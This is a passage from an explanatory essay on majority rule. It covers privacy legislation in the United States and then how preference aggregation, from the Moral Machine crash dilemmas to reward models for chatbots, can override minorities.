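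Facebook wrote the proposals, set the threshold and could abolish the users' vote. Zuckerberg controlled more than half of the shareholders' votes, the only majority that could bind the company. Users' comments had a little more effect than their ballots. Schrage credited the comments, along with talks with regulators, for clearer wording on data sharing and privacy controls.

### California's initiative

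Californians had a stronger tool, because citizens there can put a law on the ballot themselves. In 2017 Alastair Mactaggart, a San Francisco property developer, drafted one with Rick Arney and Mary Stone Ross, a former CIA analyst. It would have let people find out what companies had collected about them and who had bought it, and let them forbid further sales. The measure needed 365,880 valid signatures, and the campaign filed about 625,000.

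According to Ballotpedia's *California Consumer Personal Information Disclosure and Sale Initiative (2018)*, the campaign raised $3.05 million, 98 per cent of it from Mactaggart. Opponents raised $2.15 million, including $200,000 each from Facebook, Google, AT&T, Comcast and Verizon. Facebook said in April 2018 that it would give no more, a few weeks after the public learned that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users.

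The initiative qualified on 25 June 2018, and its backers offered to withdraw it if the legislature passed a comparable law by 28 June, the deadline for withdrawal. Capitol Weekly reports that the bill passed by 69 votes to 0 and 36 to 0 on the last day, and the governor signed it at once. The same legislature had let a narrower bill on internet providers stall the year before, so the deadline largely explains the unanimous vote. Companies preferred an ordinary statute because they could keep trying to weaken it, whereas California's legislature generally cannot amend a law that voters have passed unless that law allows it.

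They had already won some concessions. The California Consumer Privacy Act let companies charge customers who refused to have their data sold, gave companies 30 days to fix a violation before paying a fine, and limited damages. But it also gave people a right to have their data deleted, which the initiative had not included.

Mactaggart went back to the voters in 2020 with Proposition 24. It set up a state agency to enforce the privacy law, gave people more control over sensitive data such as their health and location, and ended the guaranteed 30 days. It also let the legislature amend the law only in ways that furthered its purpose. The California Secretary of State's *Statement of Vote* records 9,384,625 votes for it and 7,305,431 against, or 56.2 per cent in favour. The yes votes alone came from 37 per cent of Californians eligible to vote, so the measure would have cleared Facebook's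 threshold. Some of those who voted no wanted a stronger law. The American Civil Liberties Union in California and Ross both opposed the measure, the ACLU partly because companies could still charge people for privacy.

On the same day, 58.6 per cent of voters approved Proposition 22, which exempted companies such as Uber from having to treat their drivers as employees. The companies had spent about $200 million on the campaign. Initiatives can bypass a legislature that listens to companies, but someone has to fund them, and companies can do that too. California has its privacy law partly because one rich man took an interest in the subject.

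### What Congress has not passed

The United States has federal privacy laws for particular kinds of records, such as credit reports and video rentals, but none that covers companies in general. In 2022 a House committee approved a bill that would have done so, the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, by 53 votes to 2, but the full House never voted on it. This was partly because of industry lobbying, but the bill would also have overridden most state privacy laws, and Speaker Nancy Pelosi of California objected that it protected Californians less well than their own law did. A successor bill died in committee in 2024.

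The latest attempt is the SECURE Data Act, which John Joyce, a Pennsylvania Republican, introduced in April 2026. It would let people see, correct and delete their data and opt out of its sale and of targeted advertising. Companies would need consent to process sensitive data. The bill would also override state laws on the same subjects, including those of the 22 states with general privacy laws. Gus Bilirakis, who chairs the subcommittee handling it, argued at a June hearing that Americans' protection now depends on where they live, according to Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026). His complaint is fair, since 28 states have no general privacy law.

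Testifying for the campaign group EPIC, Caitriona Fitzgerald argued that the bill was worse than no federal law (*Testimony of Caitriona Fitzgerald*, 2026). She said it would let companies collect data for any purpose disclosed in their privacy policies and bundle consent to the sale of sensitive data into their general terms. Her position is close to what most Americans say they want. Consumer Reports' *American Experiences Survey* (2026), which questioned 2,082 adults in May, found that 90 per cent supported a law against selling sensitive personal information. Asked when companies should be allowed to sell it, 53 per cent said never, 37 per cent said only if the customer had agreed to that specific use, and just 7 per cent said agreeing once, for example when opening an account, was enough.

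At the end of August the bill had eleven sponsors, all Republicans, and was still in committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB8413* (2026). Roll Call's *Panel punts kids’ social media ban for data consent mandate* (2026) reports that on 1 September a subcommittee instead advanced a narrower bill on parental consent.

### Why a large majority can lose

The economist Mancur Olson gave the standard explanation for defeats of this kind in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). A law that protects everyone's privacy is a collective good, so people benefit from it whether or not they helped get it passed. Each person can therefore leave the work to others, and in a large group nobody notices. In a small group, each member has enough at stake to act, and the others can see who isn't contributing.

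Suppose a privacy law would be worth $20 a year to each of 200 million adults, or $4 billion in all, and would cost ten companies $200 million a year each, or $2 billion in all. One adult could give $50 to the campaign and raise the law's chances by one in a million, but her expected gain in the first year would be far less than a cent. A company that spends $1 million on lobbyists and lowers the law's chances by one percentage point saves an average of $2 million in the first year. So the company hires the lobbyists and she doesn't donate, even though adults as a group would gain twice as much from the law as the companies would lose.

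The campaign against the California initiative fits this well. Seven donors gave exactly $200,000 each, as one might expect of a group small enough to agree on shares. Fitzgerald describes the same companies lobbying in the states, where a lobbyist encouraged a Virginia legislator to introduce a weak bill that became law in 2021 and then a model for more than twenty others. She campaigns for stricter laws and has an interest in this account, but she also quotes Whitney Westerfield, a Republican state senator in Kentucky, who blamed the companies and the local chamber of commerce for blocking his stronger bill.

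Olson's argument explains why most people do not campaign, but not why some do. In the example, the $50 brings an expected benefit of $4,000 once we count everyone who would gain, so a person who cares about strangers' privacy may think it well spent. The political scientist James Q. Wilson called people like Mactaggart, who take on the cost of organising a scattered majority, policy entrepreneurs. He used the idea to explain how Americans got laws on car safety and pollution that industries had fought. Scattered majorities sometimes win, but they usually need such a person, and often a scandal as well.

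### Do people mean it?

A rival explanation, supported by good evidence, is that people tell pollsters they want privacy but do not care enough to act. Consumer Reports found that only 4 per cent of Americans use Global Privacy Control, a browser setting that tells websites not to sell their data, and that 31 per cent take none of the browser precautions it listed. In a 2017 paper the economists Susan Athey, Christian Catalini and Catherine Tucker reported that offering MIT students a free pizza made them much more willing to hand over their friends' email addresses, regardless of what they had said about privacy. At the June hearing Cliff Bentz, an Oregon Republican, admitted that he scrolls through privacy policies and clicks "yes".

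But people often have no real choice. Fitzgerald told the same hearing that every football league her eight-year-old joins requires another app, and that the only way to refuse its terms is for him not to play. Refusing is easy on iPhones, where Apple has required apps since 2021 to ask before they track someone across other companies' apps and websites. Most industry estimates suggest that most people say no.

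The two explanations are also less opposed than they seem. In *Privacy and Government Surveillance* (2026), a June survey by YouGov, 78 per cent of Americans were concerned about their privacy online and 77 per cent supported a "digital privacy bill of rights". But when asked about all their personal information online becoming public, 39 per cent thought it would be annoying but not a big deal, while 44 per cent expected something worse. Many people, then, care moderately about privacy. Olson's argument requires only that each person's stake be small, and small stakes would also lead people to trade their data for a pizza.

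Voters have supported privacy when their vote counted and took little effort, which suggests that people meant what they told pollsters. Californians approved it with 56 per cent of the vote, and Swiss voters turned down a privately run electronic identity in 2021. Still, 56 per cent is far below the 90 per cent in the Consumer Reports survey. The questions were different, but nobody in the survey had to consider what they might lose from a ban or hear an opponent's case, so the true majority is probably smaller than the polls suggest.

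### What a few people's disclosures reveal

People may also support a privacy law but do little to protect themselves because precautions work less well than they used to. In a 2014 essay, *Big Data's End Run around Anonymity and Consent*, the information ethics scholars Solon Barocas and Helen Nissenbaum described this problem as the "tyranny of the minority". A company needs only some people to reveal a sensitive fact. It finds out what else those people have in common, such as what they buy or whom they know, and then looks for the same pattern in everyone else. In 2012 The New York Times reported that the American retailer Target had done this with pregnancy. Target studied the purchases of women who had signed up for its baby-shower registry and found about 25 products that together predicted pregnancy. It could then estimate how likely its other customers were to be pregnant, though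 they had told it nothing.

Michal Kosinski, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel measured how much a company could learn in this way in a study published in 2013. They had data from 58,466 American volunteers who had shared their Facebook profiles and the pages they had "liked", about 170 per person. The researchers proceeded as follows:

1. They made a table with a row for each person and a column for each page, and marked who had liked what.
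2. They compressed each person's row into 100 numbers that kept most of the pattern.
3. They fitted a statistical model linking those numbers to facts the volunteers had disclosed, using nine-tenths of the people.
4. They used the model to predict the same facts about the remaining tenth, and repeated this until they had tested everyone.

Given one Black and one white volunteer, the model could tell which was which 95 per cent of the time. It could do the same for a Democrat and a Republican 85 per cent of the time, and for a gay and a straight man 88 per cent of the time. Few of the gay men had revealed their orientation through their likes, since fewer than 5 per cent of gay users had liked an openly gay page.

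Telling which of two men is gay is easier than finding the gay men in a large group. Suppose that 40 men in a group of 1,000 are gay, and someone sets a model of this quality to find 32 of them. It would also flag roughly 200 straight men, so only about one in seven flagged men would be gay. An advertiser would hardly mind that error rate. In a country that punishes gay sex, as India did again from December 2013 until 2018, being flagged would put both the gay and the straight men at risk. Secrecy had protected gay Indians, but it protects them much less if a company or the police can guess a man's sexuality from the music he likes.

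The 58,466 volunteers supplied enough information to expose the rest of Facebook's users. More than ten times as many people, 668,872, had voted the December before and been unable to protect those users. The volunteers were all Americans, so the model might have worked less well elsewhere, but a company with a billion users could easily collect a better sample.

In the related Cambridge Analytica affair, about 270,000 people installed a quiz app, and Facebook let the app copy data from their friends' profiles too, which gave the firm data on 50 to 87 million people. Facebook could stop this direct copying by changing its settings. Inference is much harder to stop, because a company uses only data from people who agreed and what it can already observe about the others.

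"Tyranny of the minority" is a misleading name for this. Unlike the slaveholders whose veto Calhoun defended, people who reveal facts about themselves decide nothing for anyone else and usually have no idea that they affect others. It is the company that has power over others. But the argument is sound, and it weakens the case for leaving privacy to individual choice, because one person's refusal does little if ten thousand similar people have agreed. Daron Acemoglu and colleagues, in *Too Much Data* (2022), added that this lowers the price people will accept for their data, because a company that can already guess a fact has less reason to pay for it and its owner has less reason to hide it. So the students' willingness to give up information for pizza is little evidence of how much they would value privacy if everyone had it.

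California's law also has a gap on inference. It counts a company's inferences about a person as personal information, so he can ask to see them. But if he opts out of the sale of his data, the company may still use data it collected itself to make predictions about him. Limiting what companies may collect would do more, because the method needs some data on everyone. The bill that passed its committee by 53 votes to 2 had such a limit, and Maryland has enacted one.

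### Majorities as protectors

Tocqueville's remedies slow a majority down, but the majority that wants more privacy already moves too slowly against a few companies that can lobby in every state capital at once. In the 1840 volumes, he wrote that factory owners might form a new aristocracy. He thought it one of the harshest the world had seen but also one of the least dangerous, partly because rich manufacturers had no common traditions or purpose. The technology companies have a common purpose at least when a privacy bill comes up, and their rules cover more people than any American state's laws do. A binding vote protects people from this kind of power better than a constitutional check on voters does. It can also protect small minorities, since a ban on selling data about religion or health covers a Muslim or a person with HIV as fully as anyone else.

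That protection is less dependable when the government collects the data. In the YouGov survey, 62 per cent thought that technology companies had a greater duty to protect their customers' data than to help the government fight crime and terrorism, while 20 per cent thought the opposite. When YouGov asked whose online activity the government could acceptably monitor, 24 per cent said US citizens, 36 per cent said Muslims, and 56 per cent said people in the country illegally.

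## The Moral Machine and AI training: treating majority preference as ethics

The people in the YouGov survey judged the same monitoring differently depending on whom it would reach. In June 2016, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had opened a website, the Moral Machine, that asked the public to make a harsher choice between people: whom should a driverless car kill if it cannot save everyone? Some of the researchers then proposed letting a statistical model of the answers decide what such cars do. AI companies train chatbots in a related way, by pooling people's judgements about which of two answers is better. Both methods are forms of preference aggregation, which combines many people's judgements into one ranking or decision and can turn what most people prefer into a rule for everyone.

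### The crash dilemmas

Each dilemma on the Moral Machine website showed a car whose brakes had failed. The car would kill one group of up to five characters if it stayed on course and another group if it swerved, and visitors clicked on the outcome they preferred. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reported 39.61 million decisions by 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories. The dilemmas varied in nine features, including the characters' age, sex, fitness, social status and number, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally.

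Visitors most strongly preferred to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They were 49 percentage points more likely to spare a young character than an old one, or roughly 75 per cent against 25. They also favoured women over men and executives over homeless people, though less strongly.

The researchers sorted 130 countries into three clusters. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in an "Eastern" cluster, which included Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, than in a "Southern" one, made up of Latin America and some countries with French influence. Southern visitors also more strongly preferred to spare women and fit people. Visitors from poorer countries with weaker legal institutions were more forgiving of jaywalkers, and visitors from countries with more economic inequality treated rich and poor characters more unequally.

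Personal characteristics mattered less. Almost 493,000 visitors gave their age, sex, education, income, politics and religious views, and none of these reversed any preference. As a group, older visitors also chose to spare the young.

Visitors to the Moral Machine website chose to take part, so they were not a representative sample of their countries, and Awad and colleagues told policymakers not to treat the data as conclusive. They suggested that the sample still resembled the internet-connected people who would be the first to use driverless cars. But these cars can also kill pedestrians, including older people who may never have seen the website.

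### A car that takes a vote

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, had already used 18.25 million of these comparisons, from 1.3 million people, to build a system that could make the choice. It has four steps:

1. People compare pairs of outcomes.
2. From each person's choices, the system estimates how much weight that person gives to each feature, such as the victims' age or number.
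3. It averages everyone's weights into a single set.
4. When a car faces a real dilemma, it scores the available outcomes with the average weights and picks the highest.

The car would use the learned preferences only if it could not avoid the crash and the law did not settle the matter. Noothigattu and colleagues argued that philosophers have debated ethical principles for centuries without agreeing, so machines need an approximation that society can accept. They also proved that once voters' preferences are averaged in the third step, the common voting rules would all accept the outcome with the highest score, so there is no need to debate which rule to use. The averaging therefore determines how much influence a minority gets.

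Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, calculated how often a minority gets its way when it disagrees with the majority. They modelled two groups, each with uniform preferences, and counted only the dilemmas on which the groups disagreed. A minority of 30 per cent wins about 26 per cent of these disputes, rather than a proportional 30 per cent, if the groups agree on half of all dilemmas. It wins about 13 per cent if they agree on only one in six, and none if they disagree on everything. The minority's influence therefore shrinks as disagreement grows, which is when it needs influence most.

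That calculation assumes everyone answers honestly. If people know how the averaging works, the majority can exaggerate its views just enough to cancel out the minority's. Feffer and colleagues proved that whenever neither group can gain by changing its answers, the majority wins every dispute.

The Moral Machine's visitors were far less divided than these two groups, since every demographic group leaned the same way on every feature. A model trained on their answers would therefore have favoured the young, and most old visitors would have approved. This makes the result look less like oppression, but the old visitors who agreed to it on a website had not consented on behalf of other old people whom a car might hit.

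### The German rule

Germany's transport minister had appointed a commission of fourteen, including lawyers, engineers, philosophers, car-industry executives and a Catholic bishop, to consider the same question. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) published twenty rules. In unavoidable accidents, the ninth rule strictly prohibits "any distinction based on personal features", such as age, sex, and physical or mental constitution. It also forbids offsetting one victim against another, but says that programming cars in general to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable.

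The commission relied on a 2006 ruling by Germany's constitutional court, which struck down a law that let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner. The judges held that killing innocent passengers to save people on the ground would treat the passengers as mere instruments. The commission thought that programming a car in advance was different, because nobody yet knows who the victims will be. A rule that minimises injuries could be acceptable if it lowers the risk to every road user equally, just as a vaccination programme lowers everyone's risk but may harm a few people. The members could not agree on what a car should do when several people are already in danger and it can save only some of them.

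The equal-risk test explains why sex and social status are unacceptable grounds. A car that spares executives lowers their risk and raises that of homeless people, who never get the benefit. Age is harder, because everyone who grows old was once young. Someone who lives a full life among cars that spare children is safer as a child and less safe in old age, and may well gain overall. But someone who is already 75 when the cars arrive gets only the extra risk, and the rule would still signal to every old person that their life counts for less. The commission's ban on using age is defensible, but the case for it is weaker than the case for banning status.

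In 2021, Germany's parliament passed a law that, according to CMS's *Autonomous vehicles law and regulation in Germany*, bars driverless cars from ranking lives by personal characteristics but does not explicitly bar them from counting lives. An elected majority rejected what most visitors to the Moral Machine had preferred. Awad and colleagues had warned of a strong backlash when a car sacrificed children in a dilemma.

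### Condorcet's case for numbers

Tocqueville thought that the majority's moral authority rested partly on the idea that many people together are wiser than one. The French mathematician Condorcet had published a proof of that idea in 1785. A majority can be wrong, as slavery shows, but Condorcet's jury theorem shows when its opinion is still good evidence.

Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of them right, and each voter independently has a 55 per cent chance of choosing it. The majority of three voters is right about 57 per cent of the time, the majority of 101 about 84 per cent, and the majority of 1,001 about 99.9 per cent. Right and wrong votes mostly cancel out, while the small lean towards the right answer adds up. If each voter instead has a 45 per cent chance of being right, the majority of 101 is right only about 16 per cent of the time, and adding voters lowers that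 figure further.

Noothigattu and colleagues quote a version of this argument from an earlier paper, which suggested that pooled moral views might be better than any one person's because "idiosyncratic moral mistakes made by individual humans are washed out in the aggregate". Pooling removes idiosyncratic mistakes, which differ from person to person, but it preserves a mistake that most people share.

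A shared prejudice breaks both of Condorcet's conditions. Voters who learned a belief from the same schools, newspapers or neighbours are not independent, and a thousand of them may provide little more evidence than one. They are also less likely than a coin toss to be right where the prejudice misleads them. Suppose independent voters are right 60 per cent of the time on four questions out of five, and 35 per cent of the time on the fifth, which concerns a group they dislike. On average they are still right 55 per cent of the time. But a majority vote among 101 of them is right about 98 per cent of the time on each of the first four questions and about once in a thousand times on the fifth. Adding a million voters would make the majority almost certain to be right on the first four and wrong on the fifth.

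A majority can have an excellent record overall and still be wrong about one minority nearly every time, so its average accuracy does not reveal the error. The size of the majority does not reveal it either. Nearly all the Americans polled in 1942 approved of moving Japanese non-citizens from the Pacific coast, but they had heard the same false account of the danger. The Moral Machine data also suggest a shared influence, since visitors from more unequal countries distinguished more between rich and poor when choosing whom to save. It is much more plausible that they had absorbed their country's attitudes than that inequality had taught them whose life is worth more.

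People do not readily correct for this. *Position* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026), a paper on AI and democratic discussion, describes evidence that people treat related sources of information as independent and so become overconfident.

The theorem also assumes that there is a right answer. When people choose between styles of writing, the majority's choice shows only which style is more popular. Much of the feedback used to train chatbots consists of choices like these.

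### How pooled comparisons train a chatbot

A language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, first learns to continue text by processing enormous amounts of it. Developers then teach it which continuations people want. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback:

1. The model writes two answers to the same request.
2. A rater, often a paid contractor, picks the better one.
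3. Developers use many such choices to train a second program, the reward model, to give each answer a score. The difference between two scores is meant to predict what share of raters would prefer one answer to the other.
4. They adjust the language model so that it produces high-scoring answers more often, while limiting how far it may move from its original behaviour.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that this method treats raters as interchangeable and disagreement between them as noise around a common truth. Condorcet made the same assumption. It is reasonable if the raters are judging whether a sum is correct, but not if they disagree because they have different values.

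Suppose many users ask a chatbot for a condolence note. Of 100 raters, 70 prefer a secular note and 30 prefer one that mentions God, and the users are divided in the same way. The reward model records this split accurately, as a gap of about 0.85 between the two scores. The fourth step then exaggerates it. If the model originally wrote each kind of note half the time, the mildest standard setting makes it write the secular one 70 per cent of the time. Doubling the strength of the training raises that to 84 per cent, and a strength of five raises it to 99 per cent. At that strength, nearly everyone gets the secular note, including the 30 per cent who would have preferred the other. Because this happens with every request of this kind, these users are a persistent minority in a small way.

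Halpern and colleagues report that many companies remove the disagreement earlier, by reducing several raters' choices to a single majority label for each pair of answers. If all 100 raters judge the condolence notes, the label is "secular", and the reward model's training data doesn't show that 30 of them disagreed.

This preliminary step can change which answer wins when there are more than two. Suppose a third note mentions faith only lightly. Of 100 raters, 60 rank the secular note first, the light one second and the religious one last, while 40 rank the light one first, the religious one second and the secular one last. Without majority labels, the reward model in theory ranks the notes by the average share of comparisons each wins. The secular note wins 60 per cent of its comparisons. The light one wins 40 per cent against the secular note and all of them against the religious one,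 an average of 70 per cent, so it comes first. With majority labels, the secular note comes first because most raters prefer it to each of the others.

Pooling preferences is not always majority rule. It can favour an answer that almost everyone finds tolerable, though Halpern and colleagues note the usual complaint that this leads to bland answers. Few users could find out which of these two procedures a company has followed, let alone vote on it.

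### What researchers have found

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, studied 1,500 people in 75 countries who had described in their own words how an AI system should behave. Only 49 per cent asked for truthfulness, the most common request, and each other value was requested by fewer than a quarter. People also meant different things by truthfulness: some wanted sources, some wanted expert opinion, and some wanted the system to voice unpopular views. They disagreed about how human a chatbot should seem and how strict the limits on its answers should be.

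These figures understate agreement, because people wrote only a few sentences and may hold values they didn't mention. The participants also all spoke English, and two people who coded the same answers agreed only moderately. Still, the study is a useful check on talk of "human values", because no single request was made by a majority when people were free to say what they wanted.

A model can also fail a minority before raters choose between its answers. Lily Hong Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries in 2025 and found that participants' preferences varied much more than the answers of 21 leading language models did. If every answer reflects the same outlook, raters with a different outlook can't choose one that reflects theirs. In the condolence example, the model might never write the religious note.

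Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* that a high average test score can conceal answers that consistently fail one community. They gave four current models 91 prompts that involved conflicting aims, disagreement between affected people or missing information. Only 13.7 per cent of the 364 answers dealt with the difficulty properly, and another 13.5 per cent did so in part. The test shows that an answer can seem helpful and safe while ignoring a disagreement that matters. It does not measure how often chatbots fail in ordinary use, because the researchers wrote the prompts to be difficult and call the test a demonstration.

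### Choosing a different rule

Researchers have proposed many other ways to combine preferences. The table applies four of them to the two condolence notes, assuming that each of 100 users asks for one note and that 70 want the secular kind.

| Rule | Secular notes written | Content among the 70 | Content among the 30 | Total content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always write what most raters prefer | 100% | 70 | 0 | 70 |
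| Follow a randomly chosen rater each time | 70% | 49 | 9 | 58 |
| Do the best possible for the worse-off group | 50% | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| Let each user choose | 70% | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The second rule gives the minority its proportional share, and nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences. Feffer and colleagues discuss it as an alternative to averaging but note that economists have disliked leaving important decisions to chance. It also leaves fewer people content than majority rule, because many of the religious notes go to people who wanted secular ones.

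The third rule uses a different reward for each group. In 2024, Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues proposed a method that sorts raters into groups by their choices, fits a reward model to each group, and trains the language model to serve the least satisfied group. In their tests, it improved results for minority groups by more than 33 per cent without making the majority worse off. That is possible when some answers please both groups. When no answer does, as with the two notes, the rule gives 30 people as much influence as 70, and it would give a group of three just as much.

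Another method, the maximal lottery, can choose answers at random when majority preferences form a cycle, with most people preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. But it does not help here, because when one answer beats every other by a majority, it always picks that answer, which gives the same result as the first row.

Letting users choose is clearly best for condolence notes, because one person's note does not affect anyone else's. But users lose some privacy if the company guesses what they want. A chatbot that writes religious notes for religious people without asking must keep some record of who they are, and the Dutch cards showed how a later owner can misuse an entry for religion. A setting that the user controls and that stays on the user's device avoids most of this danger.

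A car cannot offer that choice, because one decision affects everyone in the crash. For shared decisions, a system can instead let groups take turns, as Guinier proposed for elections. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) tested rules under which a fifth of the voters, if they always agree, should get their way in at least a fifth of decisions. Its experiment used the Moral Machine data to build a model of each country's preferences, then used those models as voters. The proportional rules spread satisfaction more equally between countries than a single averaged model did.

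Taking turns is a fair way for a group to decide where to eat, but it is a much less attractive way to decide whom a car should kill. If a fifth of voters want cars to sacrifice homeless people, a proportional rule gives those voters their choice in a fifth of the disputed crashes, and the fairness of the procedure does not help the homeless people who die. The German rule protects homeless people better because it does not depend on who votes.

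Some rules instead give minorities a partial veto. Polis, an online discussion tool, groups participants by how they vote on one another's statements. It can rank statements by multiplying together the share of each group that agrees, which favours statements with support in every group. Suppose 90 per cent of a group of 70 and 10 per cent of a group of 30 support a statement. It has 66 supporters out of 100 but scores only 0.09. A statement that 60 per cent of each group supports has 60 supporters but scores 0.36, so it ranks higher.

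This resembles Calhoun's concurrent majority, which also does nothing for people absent from the discussion. A version run among white South Carolinians in 1850 would have found broad support for slavery in every group.

### Talking before voting

Enríquez and colleagues think AI should help people deliberate rather than decide for them. Citizens' assemblies usually have 50 to 200 members because they need trained staff, venues and time. A language model can translate, summarise thousands of comments and find points of agreement at little extra cost per person.

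The best-known experiment, by Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind in 2024, involved more than 5,000 people in Britain. Small groups gave their opinions on political questions, a language model drafted a statement for each group, and members criticised the draft before the model revised it. Participants preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards. The revised statements kept to the majority's general position but gave some weight to the minority's criticisms.

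Deliberation can therefore help with one of Condorcet's conditions by making voters better informed, but it can harm the other, that voters' errors be independent. People who read the same summary may make the same mistake, especially if one company's model writes the summaries for everybody. Enríquez and colleagues acknowledge that such summaries often underrepresent minority views. A group could read a fluent account of its own discussion that omits the objection it most needed to consider. Participants should at least be able to read the original comments, and those who disagree should have the right to attach a statement.

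### Defaults, developers and mistaken minorities

People who defend pooled preferences can fairly say that a chatbot needs a default before a user has expressed any wishes, and that the most popular one will annoy the fewest people. That is a good argument for making the secular note the default, but it does not justify making the religious one hard to get. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found that people often distinguish between what an AI should do by default and what it should do on request. Asking raters to choose between two answers cannot capture this distinction, or how much the choice matters to them.

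A second defence of pooling is that the alternative is worse. If raters don't decide, the company's staff will, and nobody elected them. Anthropic, for example, trains its Claude models partly on a written set of principles. The objection has force, since a few hundred employees in San Francisco are a poor sample of humanity. But pooling still leaves the decision with the company, which hires the raters, writes their instructions and chooses how to combine their answers. Neuman (2026) remarks in *Justice After Identity* that a system trained to please a pool of raters is aligned with that procedure and not necessarily with justice. An advantage of written principles is that outsiders can read them and object, as they could to the German commission's rules. A reward model consists of millions of numbers, so a minority whose preferences it overrides may never find out.

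Neither method has the legitimacy of a law passed by people whom voters can remove. The German commission also lacked that legitimacy until parliament adopted its main rule.

The third defence is that the minority may be wrong. Calhoun's minority was, and a chatbot should not tell 3 per cent of its users that vaccines contain microchips because 3 per cent of raters believe it. Factual disagreements call for evidence, and counting raters' opinions is at best a substitute. Popularity does not justify hostility either. Neuman points out that people might accuse a model that resists a common prejudice of ignoring human values. The accusation would be accurate if "human values" meant whatever most people currently prefer, which is a good reason not to define the phrase that way.

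Protecting minorities therefore cannot mean giving every minority opinion its share of the answers. As with Calhoun's veto, it matters whether the outvoted people want something for themselves or want power over somebody else. A user who wants God in his own condolence note has a claim that should hold however others vote, but a rater who wants the chatbot to insult Muslims has no such claim, whether 3 or 70 raters in 100 agree with him. Telling the two kinds of request apart will often be difficult, and some users already call a chatbot's limits censorship. But people can give reasons for where they draw the line and challenge one another's reasons, which they cannot do with an average.
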